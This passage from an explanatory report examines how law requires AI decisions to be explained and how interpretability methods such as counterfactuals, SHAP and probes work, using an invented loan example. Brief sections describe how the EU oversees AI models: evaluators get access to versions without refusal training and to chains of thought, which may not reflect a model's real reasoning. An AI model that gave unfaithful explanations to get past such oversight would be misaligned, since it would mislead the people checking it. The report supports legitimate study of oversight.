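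The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, once explained what this meant for complex models. In a press release, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders owe specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* describes the accompanying guidance, under which the duty held even if the model was too opaque for the lender itself to identify the reasons accurately. In a further circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not tick reasons on the regulation's sample form if those reasons did not accurately describe the case.

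Neither circular is still in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the bureau's head, Russell Vought, as writing that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not rely on the documents during its review.

The withdrawal did not change the statute or the regulation, which contain no exception for complicated models. A court could therefore still reach the conclusion in the circulars. But the regulator no longer has published guidance rejecting a lender's excuse that its model is too complex to explain.

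### A loan refused for two reasons

An invented example shows how much depends on the form of the explanation. A bank scores each applicant on income and debt and approves anyone with a score of at least 50:

| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Low | 80 | Approved |
| Low | Low | 60 | Approved |
| Adequate | High | 70 | Approved |
| Low | High | 30 | Refused |

The applicant has a low income and high debt, so her score is 30. It would be misleading to tell her that the bank refused her because of her low income, because the bank lends to people whose income is just as low if they have little debt. High debt alone would not have led to a refusal either. The two together cost more than the sum of their separate effects, as the formula for the score makes clear:

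$$s = 80 - 20L - 10H - 20LH$$

Here $L$ is 1 if income is low and 0 otherwise, and $H$ is 1 if debt is high and 0 otherwise. The last term applies only when both are 1. If the bank told her only that low income subtracts 20 points and high debt subtracts 10, she would calculate a score of 50 and wonder why the bank had not approved her.

A counterfactual explanation avoids this difficulty by telling her what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, partly with the GDPR in mind. In its usual form, the method looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data $x$ that would have led to approval:

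$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \ge 50$$

The function $f$ is the bank's model, and $d$ measures how far the altered data $x'$ are from the real data. Anyone who can run the model on altered data can do this, even if they cannot interpret its internals. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment accepts much the same kind of information, so a bank with an opaque scoring model can still give a legally useful explanation.

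The applicant has two counterfactuals. With an adequate income, her score would have been 70, and with low debt it would have been 60. Either change would have been enough, so the choice between them depends on $d$, which the bank chooses. Suppose the bank truthfully tells her only that she would have got the loan with less debt. If it had recorded her income wrongly, this explanation would not prompt her to check it, although correcting the mistake would have got her the loan. An explanation meant to help people contest decisions should therefore give every correction that would have reversed the refusal on its own, at least when there are as few as there are here.

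Naming both factors, as a US notice should, would alert her to the income figure. But a notice giving "insufficient income" and "excessive debt" as reasons would not tell her that correcting one of them was enough, and she might give up because she could not change both. Nor is it obvious which reason is the more important. Correcting her income would add 40 points and correcting her debt only 30, whereas for someone who starts with a score of 80 the two problems cost 20 and 10. (Shapley values are one way of dividing the loss between them.)

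Counterfactuals also have limits that more careful wording cannot remove. They describe a past decision, and the bank may use a new model next year, so "you would have been approved" does not promise approval on a later application. Like other explanations of a single decision, they may also fail to reveal discrimination. If the bank requires a higher income from applicants in one part of town, an applicant who lives there could receive an accurate statement about her income without learning that the bank would have accepted the same income from someone elsewhere in town.

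### Should the bank use a model that people can read?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should use models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules or simple scoring systems, rather than seek explanations of opaque ones.

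Rudin's main objection is to explanations that approximate an opaque model with a simpler one. If the simple model always agreed with the opaque one, nobody would need the opaque one. If it agrees in only nine cases out of ten, its explanation is wrong in the tenth, and the person affected has no way to tell. She also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. She finds that the difference is often small or absent when the data are well organised and the variables have a clear meaning. In one of her examples, a few rules about age and criminal history predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in US courts.

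She therefore proposes a policy that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs as well. As a weaker alternative, organisations that sell opaque models would have to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task.

The loan example supports her to some extent. The four-row table is itself the model, so the applicant could see both ways of getting approved, and an inspector could see how the bank treats everyone else. A larger readable model can show the same thing. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia patients has separate terms for pairs of variables, and such a term could show the extra 20 points an applicant loses for having both low income and high debt. But her main objection applies less to counterfactuals than to simplified models. A counterfactual such as "less debt would have led to approval"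 is true of the bank's own model, not just of a copy, though it covers very little of what the model does.

Critics have replied that simple types of model are not always easy to understand and that people can misuse models they can read. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton points out that a linear formula with thousands of heavily processed inputs may be no easier to understand than a neural network. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a clear model with few variables were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

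Another reply is that readable models may be less accurate on some tasks, so the claim that they do as well has to be tested task by task. Where an opaque model is clearly better, refusing to use it also harms people, such as those a cruder model wrongly turns down. Rudin's proposal allows for this, because it rules out an opaque model only where a readable one performs equally well. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often readable models do perform equally well and who should have to prove it. When a bank scores loans on a few dozen financial variables, it seems reasonable to expect the bank to show how much accuracy an opaque model adds.

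EU law requires less than Rudin proposes. It lets organisations use opaque models as long as they explain the results. In 2019 she complained that the GDPR did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment has since clarified part of this by requiring organisations to explain the procedure they actually applied. A bank that cannot do so now has a legal reason to choose a model it understands. Even with such a model, the bank would still have to tell the applicant what the formula meant for her, because a complex formula alone does not count as an explanation under the GDPR.

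### When a language model makes the recommendation

Suppose the bank replaces its score with a language model that reads the whole application, including bank statements and a covering letter, and recommends approval or refusal. The bank's legal duties stay much the same. Evaluating creditworthiness is a high-risk use whatever the type of model, and if employees nearly always follow the recommendation, the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the decision still counts as automated. But the bank will find it much harder to tell applicants anything accurate about how the decision was made.

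The scoring model had two inputs, but the language model uses every word of the application, so the bank has no list of factors from which to pick the important ones. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that the model used all of her data, but this would not help her. Her spelling, her surname or an apology in her letter for a late payment may have affected the decision, and the bank will not find out unless it thinks to test for these.

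Counterfactuals are still possible, but they become less exact. To test what would have happened with less debt, the bank must change the figure wherever it appears, in the statements as well as the letter, and make sure that the rest still fits. A rewritten sentence may affect the model through its wording and not only through the lower figure. The result can also vary between runs on the same text if the software picks each token according to its probability. If the model recommended refusal in 90 of 100 runs on the real application and in 20 of 100 on the altered one, the bank could say only that less debt would probably have changed the recommendation. The applicant might reasonably ask why the bank had relied on a single run in her case. (Software that always picks the most probable token removes most of this variation, but it does nothing about the other problems.)

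The language model can also generate reasons for the refusal, such as that her income is too low for the debt she already has. A busy employee might copy these into the letter because they look like a good notice. But they are more text from the same model, and they may be plausible without reflecting what actually led to the refusal. If the bank used them, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment would require it to be able to defend them as an account of what it actually applied.

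The bank could avoid much of this by using the language model only to extract the applicant's income and debts from her documents, and then using the four-row table to decide. The model could still misread the documents, but the applicant could check the extracted figures against her own records, and the explanation of the score would be exact. This is close to what Rudin recommends. However, the bank would lose any information about her ability to repay that the rest of the application might contain, and that information may be why it wanted a language model.

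## What must developers document, and what may authorities inspect?

An applicant who doubts a bank's explanation usually cannot check it. An authority might be able to, but only if the developer kept good records or has to let officials examine the system. EU law provides for both. The records mostly concern how the developer designed and tested the system, and the wording does not require anyone to work out its internal mechanism. But since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand a general-purpose model's weights and inspect its state while it runs.

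### The file on a high-risk system

If a software company built the bank's credit-scoring system, the AI Act calls that company the provider. The European Commission's *Article 11*, an online copy of the amended provision, requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and to keep it up to date afterwards. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also give the information needed to check this to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify some kinds of high-risk system. Article 11 names no other readers, so it gives neither the bank nor the applicant a right to see the documentation.

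The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain under nine points. Point 2(b) comes closest to requiring an explanation of how the system works. It requires the provider to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters".

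A provider whose system is the four-row table of incomes and debts could do this in a few lines, because the formula for the score is the general logic and also shows how much each factor matters. It is less clear what the provider should write if a language model reads the whole application. The provider could state that a Transformer generates a recommendation from the text, that the company fine-tuned the model on past lending decisions, and that other software turns the recommendation into "approve" or "refuse". This describes the general logic, but an official could not learn from it whether an apology in a covering letter counts against applicants.

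The word "parameters" adds to the uncertainty. To an engineer, a model's parameters are its weights, and nobody can describe the relevance of each of several billion weights. In ordinary usage, though, the parameters of a credit decision are factors such as income and debt. On this reading, the provider would have to find out how much each factor affects the recommendation. It could do this by altering applications and running the model again, which would show how the model behaves without requiring the provider to examine its internal workings.

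An authority that wanted more could point to the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, in which the CJEU took "the logic involved" to mean the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. If "general logic" has a similar meaning, it isn't enough to describe what the designers intended when training has produced something else. But the GDPR's phrase concerns one person's data and exists so that she can contest a decision. Annex IV puts "general logic" among the "design specifications", next to choices that people made. Nobody specified that GPT-2 small should avoid a repeated name. The wording therefore fits the provider's own decisions better than a mechanism that the model learned. (Whether a finding about a circuit would be reliable enough to put in the file is a separate problem.)

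The annex requires more detail about how a system behaves. The provider must describe the training data and their origin, and explain its testing procedures, including the metrics it used to detect potentially discriminatory effects. It must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Point 3 adds the system's accuracy for the groups on whom the provider intends it to be used, and any unintended outcomes the provider can foresee. These figures could reveal discrimination that an explanation of one refusal would miss, such as a higher income requirement in one part of town, but only if the company had divided its test results by area.

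Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of at most €150 million. The Commission can amend Annex IV to keep up with technical progress, so the file's required contents could change without a full revision of the Act.

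### What the bank has to be able to interpret

The bank needs different information than the authority does, because it has to use the system every day. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that the deployer can understand.

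The provider has to include two items in these instructions only "where applicable": a description of the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, and information that helps the deployer interpret that output. A provider whose system has no explanation feature could reasonably say that it has nothing to describe. But the general requirement of sufficient transparency has no such condition, so the system must still meet it when the provider leaves an item out of the instructions.

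How much Article 13 requires depends on what it means to interpret an output, and the article leaves room for two readings. Suppose a system gives a loan applicant a score of 62. On the first reading, a loan officer can interpret the score if she knows that it estimates the chance of repayment, how often such estimates are wrong, and that the provider never tested the system on self-employed people. She doesn't need to know how the system arrived at 62. This reading is closer to NIST's sense of "interpretability" than to the research field of the same name. On the second reading, she must also know what the score is based on, because otherwise she can't tell a sensible 62 from one produced by a misread bank statement.

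The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable the bank's overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
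- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The item on interpreting the output adds "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This is the closest the high-risk rules come to interpretability research. But it is unclear whether "available" covers only tools that come with the system or any that the field has developed. Under the first reading, a provider that offers no tools has little to take into account. Under the second, the duty grows as research improves, and a provider might one day have to justify leaving out a method that its competitors use. Even then, the Act lists tools only as an example of what to consider.

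Under points 2(e) and 3 of Annex IV, the provider must record in the technical documentation its assessment of which oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs. An authority can therefore ask why the provider thought its measures were enough.

A tool that gives plausible but unfaithful reasons could appear to satisfy Article 14 while defeating its purpose, because loan officers might trust the system more than they should. The apartment-price study suggested that even a faithful display can distract people from a model's mistakes. To address Article 14's item on over-reliance properly, a provider would therefore have to test whether its explanations help loan officers catch errors, not just whether the officers like them.

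None of these provisions requires the provider to identify which components of a model produce an output, or how they do so. An authority could most easily base such a demand on the phrases "general logic" and "interpretation tools", but both have a less demanding reading that fits the text at least as well.

### A later start, and standards that are still missing

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for systems in Annex III, such as those for credit scoring and hiring. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices, it postponed the date by a year, to 2 August 2028.

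The legislators' main reason was that technical standards were late. Phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" are too vague for an engineer to build to, and harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into specific requirements. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system complies with the requirements the standard covers. The ISO/IEC specification on explainability does not by itself create this presumption. A provider that uses no harmonised standard must describe in its file, under point 7 of Annex IV, how it has met each requirement.

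The standards, more than the text of the Act, will therefore probably determine how much a provider has to explain. A standard might require only a description of the inputs and a table of error rates, or it might require tests of whether explanations are faithful. The European Parliament and Council state that the Commission should ensure that standards and other support are ready in time, but the new dates apply even if this support is late.

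Many countries also lack a national authority to inspect developers' files. The deadline for designating authorities was August 2025, but when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in summer 2026, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of their final choice of contact point. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still completing theirs.

The exemption for systems already on the market is broad. A provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model, as long as the design does not change significantly. A credit-scoring system that first went on sale on 1 December 2027 could remain in use for years without an Annex IV file. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. How far the exemption covers language models will depend largely on whether further training counts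 as a significant change in design, since developers retrain them often and the regulation does not mention retraining.

### When the system runs on someone else's model

The software company in the loan example probably bought access to a language model from a large AI developer instead of training its own. If so, it can't describe the model's training data or design choices unless the developer discloses them.

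The AI Act calls a model of this sort, which can do many different tasks, a general-purpose AI model, and it has separate rules for such models that have applied since August 2025. (Models already on the market by then have until August 2027.) The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer to prepare information for three audiences:

- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and national authorities can request technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation.
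- Companies that build systems on the model must receive enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" and to meet their own duties.
- The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

Annex XI sets out what the documentation for authorities must contain at a minimum. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, this includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the kinds of input and output it handles, its design specifications and training process, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. This information is useful for deciding whether a model suits a purpose, but it does not explain why the model gave a particular answer.

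Developers that publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model. This exemption makes sense if the aim is access, because anyone can then test the model or study its activations, but less so if the aim is understanding, since a small software company has no interpretability team. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

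Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision, requires them to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including attempts to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents. The article does not name interpretability, but if examining a model's internals became normal practice in evaluations, the reference to the state of the art could make some of that examination part of the duty, as with the interpretation tools in Article 14.

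The 2026 amendment also strengthened the software company's position. Once the high-risk rules apply, its written agreement with the model's developer must specify the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply fully. Suppliers of open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. Authorities will be able to fine a company that breaks this rule. It is harder to say how much a small buyer can obtain from a large developer in practice, because the standard is the "generally acknowledged state of the art" and the developer can't provide an explanation it doesn't have.

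### The Code of Practice

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to show developers of general-purpose models how they can meet these duties. Under Article 53, developers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and those that do not must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. According to the 2026 amending regulation, such codes have limited legal effect, and following one, unlike following a harmonised standard, creates no presumption of compliance.

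The Code's safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, deals mostly with testing and safeguards. It comes closest to addressing a model's internal workings when it discusses the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering. The chapter lists ways of making this reasoning transparent only as examples of emerging safety measures, so signatories can choose others.

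Signatories to the Code undertake to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, and to its chains of thought if it has them, to help monitor the model after release. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safety measures, such as one that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Models about as safe as another model already assessed are exempt.

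This access is better than testing the public product, where refusals can hide what the model is able to do. It is still much more limited than white-box access, which lets examiners study the weights and activations. A chain of thought also may not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning.

### What the Commission can demand from a model's developer

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before that date, describes a sequence of powers that starts with requests for documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information they need to assess whether the developer complies. A request must state its purpose and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading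 answers.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the information its developer provides is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then access the model through an API, the interface other software uses to connect to it, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

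Source code is of limited use here, because what the model learned is in its weights, which Article 92 does not mention.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, authorities may be given access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and may be allowed to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Their access may include every level that the developer's own employees have, and may go beyond it.

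The regulation does not define "system state", but the natural reading covers activations. Researchers had to inspect and modify activations to find the "Mary" circuit and to test the "toxic persona" feature. The access that the regulation describes would let the Commission's experts try the same methods, which an outside examiner could not use through an API that only returns text.

Other provisions make the power more practical:

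- The developer may not impose technical limits that materially hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds.
- The Commission can require the developer to turn off logs that would show what the evaluators did, so far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise a developer might learn which tests to prepare for.
- Independent experts can carry out the work. When assessing their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with the developer or other providers over at least the previous 12 months.

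The rule on independence makes it harder to find qualified experts, since many people who know how to study the largest models work for the companies that build them, or recently did. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but the Commission has to take their connections into account.

The regulation's access rules also have gaps. OpenAI's persona study compared a model before and after fine-tuning, so an investigator would need both versions to repeat it. The regulation gives access to the necessary elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a developer could argue that an earlier version is a different model. The study also relied on a large sparse autoencoder, which takes time and computing power to train. The Commission could plausibly ask to use one that the developer already has, but no provision obliges a developer to build one.

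The Commission can examine how a model works even if its developer does not understand the mechanism, and the developer is not required to have examined it first. Officials and their experts must then find an explanation themselves, and they may have a few weeks with a model that its developer has studied for months.

### Orders to explain, and penalties

For some finished products, the 2026 amendment lets the AI Office demand explanations as well as access. With certain exceptions, the Office becomes the sole supervisor of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as a chatbot from the model's developer. It also supervises AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75a, it can order the companies concerned to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems".

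This article comes closer than any other provision on inspection to requiring companies to explain a system to an authority, but it does not say what kind of explanation is enough. The AI Office might ask why a chatbot gave dangerous advice, and the company might answer with its training procedure and test results. If the AI Office then asked what inside the model caused the advice, an honest answer could well be that nobody knows. A confident but unsupported explanation would be riskier for the company, because it can be fined for incorrect or misleading information. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on companies that do not answer correctly or completely during an inspection.

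National authorities would normally supervise the bank's loan system, because the software company that built it did not train the underlying model. These authorities can see the provider's documentation and data sets. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. The Act describes the inspection of internals in more detail for the general-purpose model than for the credit decision that may depend on it.

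The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the rules on general-purpose models, including by refusing access for an evaluation. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement. Before a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in at most 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can bring its own experts to dispute what the Commission's experts think they have found inside the model.

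According to Lawfare, the AI Office's choices in its first months of enforcement were likely to show whether developers would take the Code seriously or see it as a voluntary gesture. Those choices will also show how closely the office intends to examine the inside of a model. If it mostly requests documents, it will learn what developers already know about their models and may never use the access to weights that the implementing regulation allows.

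### State laws and financial supervision

American states have focused on making developers publish their safety plans. Most of the duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar structure but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

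SB 53 does not require an independent audit. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they can lawfully report that none did. The law also does not give any state agency a power like the Commission's to examine a model's weights. California relies instead on public statements that journalists, employees and the attorney general can hold a company to. This makes broken promises easier to expose than faults the company has not noticed.

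Financial supervisors focus on the institution that uses the model. Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect in May 2027 and applies to banks and insurers. It covers AI models as well as older statistical ones. An institution must keep an inventory of its models, rate their risks, have them reviewed by people who did not develop them, and monitor them in use. The guideline can apply to a credit model that no frontier AI law covers. But a bank that buys access to a language model cannot examine its weights, so its review will rest largely on its own tests and on what the supplier discloses.

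### Notices and labels

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have a different purpose. They require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark or label certain AI-generated content, such as deepfakes. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were on the market before then have until 2 December to start marking generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect.

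A label of this kind can be perfectly accurate without explaining anything. A customer who reads that she is talking to a chatbot knows to be careful, but she doesn't know why it answered as it did. The duties compare as follows:

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Content | Date | Are internals mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities, notified bodies | Design, general logic, data, tests | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (products) | Not the learned mechanism |
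| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Instructions, limits, help in interpreting outputs | Same dates | No |
| Article 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | The deployer's overseers | Means to understand, override and stop the system | Same dates | Only "interpretation tools", as an example |
| Article 53 and Annex XI | Developer of a general-purpose model | Authorities, companies building on the model, the public | Architecture, training, tests; public summary of training content | August 2025; August 2027 for older models | Architecture and number of parameters |
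| Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Mainly the AI Office | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports | Same dates | No |
| Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | AI Office, outside evaluators | Safety measures, evaluator access | Published July 2025 | Chains of thought |
| Article 91 | Developer of a general-purpose model | Commission | Documents and further information on request | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No |
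| Article 92 and its implementing regulation | Developer of a general-purpose model | Commission and its experts | Access for an evaluation | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes: weights and system state |
| Article 75a | Companies under the AI Office's supervision | AI Office | Access to systems and explanations of them | Added July 2026 | Not specified |
| Article 50 | Providers and deployers | Users and the public | Notices, marks and labels | 2 August 2026, partly 2 December 2026 | No |
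| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The public, state authorities | Safety framework, model reports, incidents | January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The public, state authorities | Safety framework, incidents | January 2027 | No |

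## What can be learned by examining a model's inputs and internal workings?

The European Commission can now have experts inspect a large model's weights and activations, but the experts still need methods for interpreting them. Some methods change a model's input and measure how the output changes. These don't require access to the model's internals, so even a bank that rents its language model could use them. Other methods read the activations, alter them, or split them into parts that people can name. Each method supports a particular kind of claim, and it is easy to overstate what the results show.

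### Dividing a score among its causes

The refused loan applicant scores 30, while someone with an adequate income and low debt would score 80. An attribution method has to divide the 50-point difference between her low income and her high debt, and the split depends on which we count first. Low income lowers the score by 20 points when debt is low but by 40 when debt is high.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, settles this by averaging over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a popular attribution method called SHAP on it. The value for factor $i$ is

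$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all factors, $S$ is any group of factors that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score of someone with only the factors in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ come before $i$. Two factors have only two orders:

| Order | Effect of low income | Effect of high debt |
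|---|---|---|
| Income first | 80 to 60: −20 | 60 to 30: −30 |
| Debt first | 70 to 30: −40 | 80 to 70: −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −30 | −20 |

Low income therefore accounts for −30 points and high debt for −20, which add up to −50.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way to give each factor a single number and meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output, an absent factor must get zero, and a factor's number must not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much as before in every combination of factors.

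The proof takes for granted that we have already chosen whom to compare the applicant with. Suppose the bank compares her with the average of its applicants, and the four types in the table of scores are equally common. The average score is 60, so there are only 30 points to divide, and the Shapley values become −17.5 for income and −12.5 for debt. Both answers are correct, so anyone who reports a Shapley value should also report the comparison. (The number of combinations also doubles with every extra factor. Forty factors have about a trillion, so in practice the software works from a sample.)

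### When a true attribution does not help the applicant

The applicant would have got the loan if either problem had been corrected. The attribution of −30 and −20 is also correct, but it shows only how the lost points divide between the two problems, not what would have changed the decision.

The difference matters more if the bank raises its pass mark from 50 to 75. The applicant would then have to correct both problems, because only the resulting score of 80 would pass. Her attribution is still −30 and −20, because the pass mark does not affect the score. Attributing the decision instead of the score doesn't distinguish the two cases either. One problem alone doesn't cause a refusal when the pass mark is 50, so we attribute the refusal to whichever problem we count second. At 75, one problem is enough, so we attribute it to whichever we count first. When we average over the two orders,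 income and debt each get half the responsibility at either pass mark, even though a single correction would be enough only at 50.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) found the same effect in a simulation with 71,938 real loans from the platform Lending Club. The simulated lender refused anyone whose estimated chance of default was above 23%. One refused applicant would have got a loan by either asking for less money or having a higher income. When the lender lowered the cutoff for refusal by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but SHAP gave each factor a weight of 0.5 before and after. SHAP also ranked the same factors highest for this applicant and another, but one had 15 counterfactual explanations, the other had 6, and they shared only one.

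*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason for caution as well. It considers methods, such as SHAP, whose numbers add up to the gap between the model's output and a baseline. It proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, a person who sees only the attribution cannot in general do better than guessing whether a small rise in some factor would raise or lower the output. Because of the adding-up requirement, the numbers depend partly on how the model treats inputs very unlike the applicant's. Two models can therefore give her identical attributions but respond to a small pay rise in opposite ways. The result does not cover simple cases such as linear models, and a user who knows more about the model may be able to do better. To find out what a change would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend simply making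 the change and running the model again, as often as necessary.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, cites a study in which some attribution methods produced much the same picture whatever model they were applied to. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends also running any explanation method on a meaningless baseline, such as a model with random weights. An explanation that looks just as good on the baseline does not reflect how the real model works.

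### Which words led to a long answer?

"Mary" is a single token, so an attribution has one score to divide among the words of the sentence. If the bank's language model writes a page explaining its recommendation, there are hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability, and researchers must decide how to combine them. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities and attributes the total:

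$$\mathrm{SLP}(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the loan example, $x$ would be the application, $y_t$ the token at step $t$ of the recommendation, and $y_{<t}$ everything the model had written before that token. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) instead attributes each token's score separately and then averages the results.

Either way, each word of the application gets one number. But if the recommendation has 300 tokens and one of them is "refuse", that token is only one three-hundredth of the average. The rest may reflect why the model spelled the applicant's name as it did or wrote in a formal tone.

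Averaging also misses influence that passes through text the model has already written. *The Metagame*, for example, discards the attributions to generated tokens and leaves them to future work. Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that omitting this influence makes explanations incomplete, especially when a model reasons in writing before it answers.

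In an invented example, a model first outputs "overindebted" and then "refuse". An attribution method finds that "refuse" depends 80% on "overindebted", 10% on the application's income figure and 10% on its debt figure. Income and debt seem equally important if we count only their direct influence. But "overindebted" depended 90% on the debt figure and 10% on the income figure. Including this indirect influence gives debt $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ and income $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$.

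Walker and Ewetz do this for a whole text. If the matrix $A$ holds the direct shares, the total influence along all routes is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. On models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% over methods that count only direct influence. They present the result as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not as an account of the model's internal computation. To keep the sums stable, they also set negative influences to zero. A good repayment record that made the model less inclined to refuse would therefore vanish from an explanation of the refusal, although the applicant might want to know that it had counted in her favour.

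### What probes find

Someone with access to the activations can ask what information they contain. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the activations the model computes while processing it. Researchers label a set of texts, run the model on them, save the activations from one layer, and train the classifier to predict the labels. The model itself does not change. In the simplest version, the probe's estimate is

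$$p = \sigma(w^\top \bar{x} + b)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the vectors at all positions in the text, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets $w$ and $b$.

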